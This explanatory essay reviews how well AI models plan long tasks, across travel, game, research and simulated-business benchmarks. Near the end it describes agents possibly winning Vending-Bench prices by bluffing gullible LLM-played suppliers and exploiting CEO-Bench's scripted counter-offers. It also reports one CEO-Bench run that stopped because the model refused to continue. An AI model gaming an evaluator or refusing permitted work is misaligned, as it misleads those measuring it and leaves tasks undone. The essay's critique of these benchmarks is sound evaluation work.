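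The pace is uncertain too. Cotra puts it at a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025. With a doubling every seven months, the wait from 16 hours would be about two years. Progress could also speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the estimate is hard for outsiders to assess.

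Even an accurate forecast would be about single software tasks, not about a launch that depends on other people.

### Does a longer horizon mean better planning?

METR's researchers have listed ways their tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, so the goal has to be clear enough for a program to check. No task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes. Witkin quotes this list in *Against the METR graph* as part of an argument that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers.

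The lamp launch differs on all these points. It depends on two suppliers, an engineer and a salesperson. Its reserve is $10,000, and a wrong mould order could make the company miss the fair. Lee adds that goals in real workplaces can change during the work, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. A model could therefore get much better at METR's tasks without getting better at choosing a supplier whose order book it can't see.

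The opposing view is that nobody can finish a long task without planning. Someone who spends two days building software has to decide what to build first and notice which parts depend on others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* defines an agentic task as one that requires planning what actions to take and then carrying them out. On this view, models must have become better at planning as they went from 4-minute tasks to 12-hour tasks in three years.

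That is probably right, and it fits the long valid plans that recent models write for formal problems. But software gives quick feedback, so an agent that repairs a poor plan 20 times gets the same score as one that planned well from the start. METR's horizons are good evidence that models can organise about a day's work with quick feedback, but much weaker evidence about a mould order, where the first feedback may arrive after ten weeks.

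The tasks that METR added in November come closer to this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation resembles planning a launch because the designer has to foresee what will go wrong when other people use it. Newsroom America relays a likely reason for the weakness: reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A launch plan's success is both hard to define and slow to confirm.

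### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published success rates for work that its own researchers gave to agents. In its first report, in September 2026, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update, estimates how often agents succeed on their own:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
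|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates rose quickly, but they are far lower than one would expect from METR's time horizons. If an agent completes 50% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks, then on a METR-type curve it should complete about 73% of six-hour tasks.

Some of the difference may come from how the two organisations count hours. Naam points out that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's six hours are an expert's hours, they could equal as many as 60 hours on METR's scale, for which the same curve predicts 21%. OpenAI's 35% lies between the two predictions.

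Naam thinks the gap is too large for this explanation. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that forecasts based on METR's data overstate these lengths 33-fold and 41-fold. But those forecasts extrapolate the lengths from a general index of model capability. OpenAI's figure is about 15 times shorter than the 4 hours he gives for Claude Mythos Preview, and faster experts could account for most of that difference. This comparison still mixes different models, and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

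Success also depended heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them, and 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. An average horizon doesn't show differences of this size. For the lamp company, an agent might reliably check the supplier's weekly reports long before it can reliably decide, on 20 May, whether to switch suppliers.

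## How good are the plans that AI systems write for people to carry out?

An agent that does the work itself can repair a poor plan along the way. The lamp company's owner has fewer chances to do that, because an engineer, a salesperson and a supplier will carry out parts of the plan, and they may work for weeks before anyone notices a fault. The quality of the written plan therefore matters more. The easiest faults to test for are those a program can detect, such as exceeding the budget.

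### Every line is right but the total is wrong

Suppose the owner asks a model to plan the company's week at the trade fair and to pay for it from the $10,000 reserve. The stand is free but empty, and the owner and the salesperson will stay for four nights. The model proposes this budget:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Furniture and lighting for the stand | $3,800 |
| Safety certificate for the lamp | $2,900 |
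| Two hotel rooms, four nights at $190 | $1,520 |
| Insurance and electricity for the stand | $900 |
| Fuel and tolls for the van | $680 |
| Leaflets | $650 |
| Total | $10,450 |

Every price in the plan is correct, the hotel is next to the hall and has free rooms, and the certificate will arrive in time. But the total is over the budget limit, so the company can't pay for it. A program that scored the six items and the budget limit separately would still give the plan six out of seven, or 86%.

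A hotel across town at $130 a night would save $480 and bring the total down to $9,970. But the owner would then have to park the van at the hall for $20 a day, and four days of parking would raise the total to $10,050. To fix the total, the model has to reconsider items that were correct and check what else each change affects.

### Travel and shopping

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on planning trips. It contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, and provides tools for searching nearly four million records of flights, hotels, restaurants and sights. A plan passed only if it met every requirement, including common-sense ones such as not repeating a restaurant. GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time and the other models never did, although graduate students had written a valid plan for every request.

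*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder and more detailed. Its 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, require a schedule accurate to the minute and an itemised budget. The model will find some obstacles only if it checks for them, such as a museum that is closed on the chosen day or a flight with two seats left for a party of four. In another 120 tasks, the model has to fill a shopping cart at the lowest total price, which can mean buying a more expensive item because it unlocks a coupon.

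A program gives each travel plan two scores. The common-sense score covers eight categories, such as opening hours, routes and arithmetic, and a plan earns an eighth of the score for each category in which it passes every check. The personal score is 1 if the plan meets all the traveller's stated wishes and 0 otherwise. A plan counts as fully correct only if both scores are perfect.

The first four rows below come from the paper. The last comes from the benchmark's web page, Qwen's *DeepPlanning*, which the researchers updated in March 2026.

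| Model | Common-sense score | All stated wishes met | Plan fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on | 79.3% | 70.9% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 78.7% | 65.9% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.4% | 25.1% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max effort | 86.1% | 80.3% | 61.5% |

GPT-5.2 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on both partial scores, but Claude wrote far more plans with no faults because its faults were concentrated in fewer plans. If failures in the eight categories and failures to meet the stated wishes had been independent, about 31% of GPT-5.2's plans would have had no faults (0.885⁸ × 0.833), close to the actual 35%. The same calculation gives only 24% for Claude, well below its actual share. Among plans that were not fully correct, the average common-sense score works out at 82% for GPT-5.2 and 64% for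 Claude, or about one and a half failed categories per plan for GPT-5.2 and about three for Claude.

An owner would probably prefer Claude's results even if its success rate were no higher, because it is easier to notice that a plan is faulty when it has three kinds of fault than when it has a single wrong total. Still, nearly four in ten of Claude's plans had a fault, and the trips lasted a week at most.

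Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower on the travel tasks than on formal planning problems, but the travel tasks also required it to decide what to look up. GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per trip. Turning thinking on usually improved scores on these tasks. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 6.7% to 22.7%, though Qwen 3.5 Plus fell from 26.3% to 25.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common faults were in how the parts of a plan fitted together, such as overlapping times or a poor combination of items and coupons. They counted 101 of these faults in 80 travel runs and 52 in 60 shopping runs. The model also broke limits the request did not mention, such as the number of seats left. Sometimes it found the right fact but copied it wrongly into the plan.

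The test itself may have caused some of the failures. A language model converts each travel plan into a fixed format for the grading program, so a conversion error could cause a good plan to fail. In March, Qwen revised several shopping tasks and corrected wrong answers in the key. GPT-5.2's share of perfect carts then rose from 54.2% to 61.4%.

### Needs that nobody wrote down

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 800 travel requests, 267 of which were impossible. GPT-5.6 refused 97% of the impossible ones and gave the correct reason. That is encouraging after o1-preview's poor record on impossible block-stacking problems, though the tasks are very different. But GPT-5.6 wrote a fully valid plan for only 46.2% of the possible trips, and the median model did so for 6.6%.

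Most of GPT-5.6's failures involved needs that the traveller had not stated. A request might mention elderly travellers or children, for example, without listing the facilities they need. GPT-5.6 fully met these needs on 46.3% of the trips where they applied, compared with at least 86.7% for every other requirement.

This figure depends on how Qi and colleagues defined a need. They used a fixed table that matches each type of traveller to certain facilities, but a hotel may suit an elderly couple without having any of the facilities listed for them. Every request has a reference plan that earns full marks, so a perfect score is possible, but a human travel agent might not achieve one without seeing the table. The models could also make only 15 paid tool calls per trip, far fewer than GPT-5.2 used in DeepPlanning.

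A plan can also satisfy every rule and still be unpleasant to follow. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and found that they favoured feasible but exhausting itineraries. A language model simulated the travellers' fatigue, so the finding depends on how accurate that simulation was. But a sample plan in the DeepPlanning paper fits that finding. Its budget adds up correctly to 2,923 yuan, but it puts three people on a train at 06:19 and keeps them out until 18:53, with an hour's rest in the afternoon.

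The lamp plan could go wrong in the same way. The owner can give the launch only a quarter of their working time and may not think to say so. A model could write a plan that meets every stated deadline and stays within the budget but requires 30 hours of the owner's time each week in August.

### Plans with no chance to correct them

Some decisions have to be final before the work starts, as when the owner orders the moulds. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) tests planning under this constraint in a fantasy game. The model reads a complete description of the game world, then writes one program to collect materials, make equipment and defeat a specific monster. It gets no feedback while the program runs, so a wrong quantity near the beginning can make every later step fail.

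The 180 standard tasks have nine levels of difficulty. The easiest take about 40 actions on average and the hardest about 660. In a harder version of the top level, the character starts without the necessary skills and has to practise on simpler items first.

| Tasks | Grok 4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine standard levels | 92% | 84% | 63% |
| Hardest standard level | 80% | 55% | 25% |
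| Hardest level, with skills to learn first | 65% | 15% | 10% |

The lower two rows have only about 20 tasks per level, so each task changes a figure by about five points. GPT-5's fall from 55% to 15% is still too large to dismiss as noise. The extra requirement resembles a step that is easy to leave out of a launch plan, such as training the salesperson before the fair.

Miscounting materials or using the wrong location was seldom the only reason the better models failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 22% of all tasks solely because it chose the wrong set of equipment, and 1% solely because it carried out the right choice badly. A model making the more common mistake for the lamp company would choose the wrong supplier and then write a careful schedule for it.

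Thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 17% to 44%. At the second level, Qwen3-32B solved more tasks in ten attempts with thinking than in 200 without it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The number of actions overstates how much the model had to plan, because a program can repeat an action hundreds of times with one line of code.

### Schedules and project plans

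Travel benchmarks check hours and prices that the model can look up. Most durations in a launch schedule are estimates, and a program can't check in March whether ten weeks for the moulds is right.

A schedule can be unrealistic even when each date in it is reasonable. Suppose the circuit board, the moulds, the packaging and the safety certificate each have an independent 90% chance of being ready on the planned date. The chance that all four are ready on time is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A reviewer who checks the dates one at a time could approve each of them and miss the roughly one-in-three chance that something is late.

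Few studies compare AI-written schedules with those of professionals. *A systematic review of generative AI usage for IT project management* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Barcaui and colleagues compared a project plan by GPT-4 with one by a human project manager on coherence, completeness and structure. These are qualities of the document, and a plan could have all of them but still allow six weeks to make moulds when the work takes ten.

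Duration estimates are easier to grade, because the records of a finished project show how long it took. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Cost and Duration* (2024) tested a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training in estimating the cost and duration of software projects. The model did better than simple machine-learning methods, but in the main comparison its average error was about 4% larger than that of the best conventional method. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the study compared it with other programs rather than with experienced estimators. A newer model might do better, but a small company making its first lamp has no past projects to check the model's estimates against.

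More recent evidence is mixed and comes from very few people. In *LLM-Augmented Flow for Project Conformation and Task Complexity Evaluation* (2026), four reviewers rated documents that a language model had written for the early stage of a software project. Three of them rated the entries for a task-management system, two as good and one as acceptable. All four rated the functional specification, which describes what the software must do, as bad. The specification also took more time, tokens and money to write and update than any other document. This doesn't show that extra computation made it worse, since a specification is probably harder to write than a task list, but the resources spent on a document did not indicate its quality.

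Using AI during a project can also make the project harder to schedule. Managers in *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (2026) said their plans increasingly had to include time for reviewing and integrating AI output, and its uneven quality made deadlines and rework harder to predict. If the lamp's engineer uses an AI system to design part of the circuit board, the schedule should include time to check the design.

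None of these studies asked both a current reasoning model and professional planners to schedule the same projects in advance, then compared their schedules with the actual dates. Without such a study, there is little basis for saying how an AI-written launch schedule compares with a product manager's.

### Research plans and rubrics

When no program can check a plan, researchers can ask experts to grade it or give the grader a rubric, a list of points that a good plan should cover. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a paper from late 2025, applies this approach to research plans. Its instructions require the model to explain how it will carry out each step and why the step is necessary. The plan must also account for confounders, outside factors that could produce a misleading result.

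Grading with a rubric is more consistent than grading by general impression, and it can catch omissions. But a plan can get credit only for points that the rubric's writer thought of. One version of the instructions also includes the rubric and tells the model to address every point. A high grade then means the model can cover a list it was given, which is easier than foreseeing what belongs on the list.

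A rubric for the lamp launch might award a point for including a fallback in case the moulds are late. A plan to switch to the faster supplier would earn the point even if the company would already have spent the money it needed to switch. A better rubric would require that the company can still afford the fallback on the day it would need it. Someone who has run a launch might think to check this, but rewarding a model for satisfying the simpler rubric does little to encourage that check.

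Investors who rate a business plan face the same difficulty, because they score a document before anyone has tried to sell the product.

### Ratings before and after the work

In one study, experts rated research ideas about language models, some written by human researchers and some by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the AI ideas higher scores. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested whether these ratings predicted how well the ideas would work in practice. Forty-three researchers each carried out one idea, chosen at random within their preferred topics, and had three months to do it.

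The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method, so they couldn't replace a weak idea with a better one. Each then wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers graded the results without knowing whether the idea came from a person or an AI system. This design comes unusually close to measuring the quality of a plan separately from the effects of replanning.

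| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. On effectiveness, the AI ideas scored 1.2 points higher than the human ideas before people carried them out, and 0.7 points lower afterwards.

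The study is good evidence that the early ratings of the AI ideas were too high, but weaker evidence that the human ideas were better. When Si and colleagues treated each of the 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every main measure except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and when they counted each project once, none of the final differences was significant.

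The researchers assigned the ideas at random, which makes it less of a concern that the AI ideas started with higher scores and so had further to fall. It would be a serious problem if they had picked the ideas with the best early scores, since some of those scores would have been lucky. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for following the original idea and for code quality.

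Other differences are harder to rule out. The people carrying out AI ideas worked for 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for those carrying out human ideas. Either the AI ideas needed less work or they got less effort. Of the 66 people who joined the study, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons according to Si and colleagues. If people were more likely to give up on weak projects, the final scores would be too high, and we can't tell from the study whether both groups' scores were inflated equally.

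The early ratings missed weaknesses that became visible only when someone ran the experiments, because reviewers had to guess whether a method would be effective. In most cases, an idea's scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting even tended to excite reviewers less once the work was done.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which breaks the study into its reasoning steps, attributes the gap to both the ideas and the judges. That seems right. The judges overrated AI ideas in particular, since human ideas kept nearly the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. This is perhaps because a language model can make an untested method sound more convincing than it is.

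Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not trained to reason at length, and a newer model might notice more of these weaknesses before it wrote the plan. It might also write more persuasively about the weak parts it missed. The study doesn't show which effect would be larger, but an owner can't rely on a high grade for any model's plan to predict how the plan will go.

### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The researchers offered a randomly chosen half of them an AI adviser through WhatsApp and tracked the businesses' revenues and profits. The adviser was GPT-4 with instructions to act as a Kenyan business mentor.

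*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found no clear effect on average. In the version published in *Management Science*, businesses that had been doing poorly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of the AI adviser, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 2.5%, which would be hard to detect among a few hundred small businesses whose income varies a lot.

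The difference between the groups is better supported than either figure alone. It was more than 0.20 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely the businesses' results varied. The estimated loss for the weaker businesses rose slightly, from about 8% in the working paper to nearly 10% in the published version. The study detected no average effect, but that doesn't prove there was none.

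The stronger and weaker entrepreneurs differed in which advice they chose to follow. The researchers found no sign that better questions or better advice explained the stronger entrepreneurs' results. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' account for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, identifies the entrepreneur's own judgement as the key factor.

An expert who graded only the adviser's messages would have missed this, because similar messages could help one business and harm another. People who grade a written plan usually assume that someone competent will carry it out as written. Si and colleagues came close to ensuring that, but the Kenyan entrepreneurs could take some suggestions and ignore the rest, as most owners would.

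The experiment is limited evidence about months-long plans because GPT-4 is an old model that does not reason at length before answering, and because the entrepreneurs asked it for advice as they went along instead of committing to one plan. A reasoning model might give fewer bad suggestions, which would help the people least able to recognise them. But if it gave the lamp company's owner ten sensible ideas and the owner had money for only three, the result would still depend on which three the owner chose.

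## Can an AI system run a simulated company for a year?

In a simulated business, researchers can see how a model's decisions turn out months later without waiting that long. The model decides what to buy, sell or build, and a program calculates the sales, costs and cancellations and moves the date forward. In one of these simulations, Claude Opus 4.6 got through a year in about 70 minutes. Researchers can also restart the same company from the first day, which nobody can do with the lamp launch.

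Simulations also include delayed effects, hidden facts and a changing market, which the travel and puzzle tests mostly leave out. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), it runs a start-up that does contract work, and in *CEO-Bench* (Chen and colleagues), it runs a subscription software company.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | YC-Bench | CEO-Bench |
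|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 year | 1 year | 500 days |
| Starting money | $500 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Runs per model | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| What the model can't see | Which suppliers are honest | Which clients understate the work | Customers' satisfaction and budgets, competitors' schedules |

### A vending machine in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, has the model find wholesalers on the internet, order stock by email, fill a vending machine and set prices. Sales depend on the weekday, the season, the weather and the price. The location costs $2 a day, which would use up the starting $500 in 250 days if the machine sold nothing. A run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

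Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or promise one thing and deliver another. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. A model needs a second supplier for the same reason the lamp company needs a second mould maker.

The scores below come from the leaderboard in late September 2026.

| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
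| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± $1,367 |

GPT-6 Astra made about $41 a day. Andon Labs finds that the best score has risen by about $822 a month as new models have come out. With five runs each, the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is too small to show which is better.

According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Staying steady through the 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run is an achievement, but it has more to do with execution than with planning. Unlike the lamp company, which orders its moulds once, a model that has found a fair supplier and a few popular snacks can repeat the same cycle of ordering and selling for months, and each order pays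 off fairly soon.

### Clients who understate the work

In YC-Bench, the model runs a company with eight employees and six clients. It chooses contracts from a market, assigns staff to them and has to meet payroll every month. If salaries start at the midpoints of their ranges, payroll is about $47,000 a month at first, so the company's $200,000 would last a little over four months without income. Salaries also rise with every contract the staff complete.

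About a third of the clients are what He and colleagues call adversarial. Their contracts make up 32% of the market and pay competitively, so the model can't identify them by price. Once the model accepts one, the work grows at least threefold and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward.

Suppose a model picks contracts at random and completes every honest one. For each $100 of advertised rewards, it earns $68 from the honest contracts and pays about $11 in penalties on the others, which leaves $57. A model that avoided the bad clients would earn the full $100.

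He et al. ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, and GLM-5, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, averaged $1.21 million. GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Two more models made a smaller profit, and the other seven lost money. Failing to detect bad clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies.

The models' instructions warned that some clients were unreliable and named a command they could use to check each client's successes and failures. Yet in about two-thirds of the runs, the model never wrote a note to avoid any client, and half of the models accepted bad contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random.

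Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more formal planning problems than any single classical planner, went bankrupt in two of its three runs. It wrote almost no notes and inspected almost no contracts. The model could plan hundreds of steps when a file stated every rule, but in this simulation it first had to look for the facts that mattered.

### Good notes and bad decisions

The models in YC-Bench see only the last 20 turns of their conversation. To remember anything older, a model has to write it in a scratchpad, a page of notes that reappears at every turn. He et al. call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. The three best models wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, and eight of the other nine wrote fewer than one.

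The ninth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but went bankrupt in two of three runs and averaged $103,000. At turn 7 of one run, it wrote down a sound rule for accepting a contract: divide the work by the team's speed and compare the result with the deadline. It also wrote that it should take one contract at a time. At turn 8, it accepted four contracts without inspecting any, and it averaged more than seven at once over the whole run. Of its 17 failed contracts, 41% would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them.

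That was partly due to the instructions, which told the models to run several tasks at once whenever possible, even though employees on two tasks work on each at half speed. Sonnet came up with a better rule but didn't follow it.

Grok 4.20 had a similar problem. It correctly recorded in its notes that the company had enough money for one more month. Then, with six days' money left, it accepted a contract from a client it had never satisfied. It also accepted a contract in March that it neither finished nor cancelled in the 81 days before the company went bankrupt.

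Gemini 3 Flash hardly reflected, writing only about two notes per run. It repeated the same crude routine of four commands every turn: accept a contract, assign all eight employees, start work, move time forward. It accepted 12 bad contracts and failed all of them, but still averaged $394,000, nearly four times as much as Sonnet.

In August of one run, even Claude Opus 4.6, which rewrote its notes about 34 times per run, accepted a contract from a client it had blacklisted. That run ended with $750,000, about half the average of its other two runs.

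A more capable model may simply write more notes and also make better decisions, so none of this shows that writing notes causes success. He and colleagues also tested memory by letting four models see more of their past conversation. Three did best with 30 turns instead of 20, and GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds rose by 123%, but all three did worse with more than 30. GPT-5.4 did best with 20. With 30, it completed far fewer contracts because it issued fewer commands per turn. So forgetting hurt some of these models, but a longer record didn't reliably help them decide.

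### One delayed decision, step by step

Mistakes in YC-Bench usually become apparent within weeks, when a deadline passes. CEO-Bench has longer delays, and the example of a single investment shows how they work. The example uses a simplified version of the simulator's rules, and its numbers are invented except for the range for copying.

Suppose 400 potential customers would each pay $25 a month for the company's software if its quality reached 50 points. It is now 48.

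1. On day 100, the agent pays $60,000 for a research project. Cash falls immediately.
2. On day 121, the project finishes. The agent could not know the date or the size of the improvement in advance. Quality rises by five points, to 53.
3. On day 130, the 400 new customers pay their first monthly bills, $10,000 in total.
4. On day 175, a competitor launches a better product, which raises what customers expect. A competitor can copy a random share of the agent's general improvements, between 20% and 50%. This one copies 40%, or two points, so customers now expect 52. They stay.
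5. On day 240, the competitor copies 40% of the remaining three points, another 1.2. Customers now expect 53.2 and the software offers 53.
6. On day 250, the next billing date, all 400 cancel. They have paid four times, so the project has brought in $40,000 and lost $20,000.

If the second launch had come after day 280, the customers would have paid at least six times and covered the cost. An agent that thought carefully on day 100 could have worked out that it needed six payments. It could also have noticed that competitors are slower to copy improvements made for one group of customers, and spent the money on those improvements. But it could not have worked out when the competitor would launch, because the simulator hides that schedule.

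The agent can't see the 50-point threshold either and has to infer it from signs such as cancellations and complaints. Demand also varies with the season and the economy, so a good month after day 121 might have nothing to do with the project.

Strong models try to look ahead despite this uncertainty. On day 77 of one run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a small simulation of the business, with separate assumptions for a disaster, a pessimistic case, a base case and an optimistic case. Its forecasts of cash 26 weeks later ranged from about minus $8 million to plus $30 million. The agent could use the simulation to work out the consequences of each set of assumptions, but not to find out which set was true.

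### Did any model beat a fixed rule?

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and highlighted its best run. In their revised paper of July 2026, only three models ended their best run with more than the $1 million they started with. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, and the other two were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. A baseline that follows fixed rules and never calls a language model reached $15.8 million, more than any of the models.

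The best of three runs overstates what someone who gets only one run should expect. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-5.5 reached $21.3 million in its best run but went bankrupt in the other two.

Press coverage still carries the higher numbers from that earlier version. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* gives $47.15 million for Claude Fable 5 and $27.8 million for Claude Opus 4.8, both well above the same $15.8 million baseline set by the fixed rule. In the revised version, no model beats that baseline. The Decoder also notes that one of the earlier Fable 5 runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in the other two, so the score listed for Fable 5 partly reflects Opus 4.8's work.

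The baseline follows a plan that is nearly all fixed before the first day. It charges $12, $25 and $55 for three versions of the software and sells to a single group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group, $200 a day on general development and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. It stops this spending if cash falls to $100,000. Otherwise it adjusts only its server capacity and support budget, according to use and the number of customers. It never researches the market, negotiates or reads complaints.

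The comparison was unfair to the agents, which could revise everything every week but still lost to the baseline. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the baseline policy and kept the best, using the same random seed (the number that fixes a simulation's chance events) that they used for the models. The baseline therefore had 24 trial runs in the simulated world where it was scored, while the models had none. The baseline also advertised in the best channel according to the simulator's own table, while the agents had to infer the best channel from sales records.

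The baseline shows that a simple plan could make nearly $15 million, which counts against the idea that the market changes too fast for anything except constant adaptation to work. But it doesn't show that anyone could have identified that plan on day 1, and the lamp company's owner can't launch the lamp 24 times and keep the best attempt.

### Is the length of the run to blame?

Chen and colleagues cut the simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the agents to maximise their cash by then. Most models still made no profit, which suggests that the length of the run was not the only reason they failed.

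The short version has its own difficulty, though. The company starts with no customers and bills them monthly, so early spending has little time to pay off. In its best full run, Claude Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30 and ended with $12.6 million. An agent that invested the same way in a 50-day contest might well lose. The test does show that the models adjusted poorly to a nearer deadline, and that the number of days isn't the only difficulty.

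Removing the competitor had a much larger effect, making the task far easier. This fits the worked example, in which the research project would have paid for itself if the market had not changed. Planning over a long horizon is hard partly because more can change before an investment earns back its cost.

The harness also mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues mostly used a minimal program that gave the agent a terminal and a few file tools. When they ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, their developers' own coding tools, both agents took fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that instructions written for software engineering caused this. A bank balance in CEO-Bench therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and a small company that bought the same model in a different product might find that it manages noticeably worse.

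The minimal harness also clears the agent's history at the start of every simulated week, keeping only its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. Chen and colleagues chose this because two ready-made harnesses could not manage such long records reliably. Over 500 days, the agent starts afresh about 70 times. Its reasoning from week 10 is available in week 11 only if the agent wrote it down, so a plan that spans months has to be in the memory file. If an agent ran the lamp company's launch, it would need to note in March that 20 May is the last safe day to switch suppliers, in a file that it will read on 20 May.

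### Suppliers who believe anything

Chen and colleagues criticise the original Vending-Bench and its successor because a language model plays the suppliers and can reward an agent for promises that no real business would believe. An agent might get a low price by promising enormous future orders it cannot pay for, whereas a real supplier would ask for a deposit.

The criticism matters because negotiating good prices is one of the two habits that separate the best models on Vending-Bench 2 from the rest. If some of those prices come from bluffing gullible suppliers, part of the score measures a skill that would fail outside the simulation. However, Chen and colleagues don't quantify the effect, and Vending-Bench 2 includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent. Bargaining is also a real business skill. Rerunning the benchmark with a fixed minimum price for each supplier and comparing the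 rankings would show how much of the best models' lead depends on persuasion.

CEO-Bench mostly avoids the problem by using explicit rules, which an agent can't fool with promises but can still exploit by learning their patterns. When one of its business customers rejects an offer, it makes a counter-offer that moves closer to its true maximum each time. A customer willing to pay $100 might offer $60, then $80, then $90, then $95, before it stops replying after a set number of turns. An agent that learned this pattern could get a better price by holding out for a few rounds, which would work less well with real buyers.

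The simulations are also much simpler than the businesses they imitate. CEO-Bench reduces the product to a quality score and leaves out compliance, security and fundraising. In YC-Bench, the company can't hire or fire anyone. The agent can also look up each employee's exact speed at each kind of work, which the lamp company's owner can't do for the engineer.

### From bank balances to planning

Models that do well in one simulation can do poorly in another. Claude Fable 5 was one of only three models to make a profit in CEO-Bench, but it averaged about $5,700 on Vending-Bench 2, roughly half of what Claude Opus 4.7 made there. In CEO-Bench, Opus 4.7 never finished with more money than it started with. Chance or differences in harnesses or effort settings could explain part of this reversal, but the two businesses also reward different behaviour. Fable 5's vending balance grew fairly steadily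 once the model had found workable suppliers and products, while its software company lost more than a third of its cash before earning anything back. Opus 4.7 tended to respond to setbacks by cutting spending, which kept its software company in business but stopped it from growing.

Chen and colleagues looked for signs of planning in the runs. The more successful models made smaller errors when they forecast their cash four weeks ahead, and they used the word "if" more often in their notes. The forecasts are the better evidence because anyone can check them against what happened. Counting a word is a rough measure at best, and a model may not act on what it writes, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6's excellent rules in YC-Bench.

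Chen and colleagues ran the models at their highest reasoning settings. Unlike the effort studies on shorter tasks, CEO-Bench has no comparison with less reasoning, so it can't show what longer reasoning contributed to these results.

There are also too few runs to call any model dependable. None of the three best models in YC-Bench went bankrupt in its three runs, but a model with that record could still have a true bankruptcy rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. In CEO-Bench, all three runs of each model used the same random seed, so they show how much a model's results vary in one simulated world but are weak evidence of how it would do in another.

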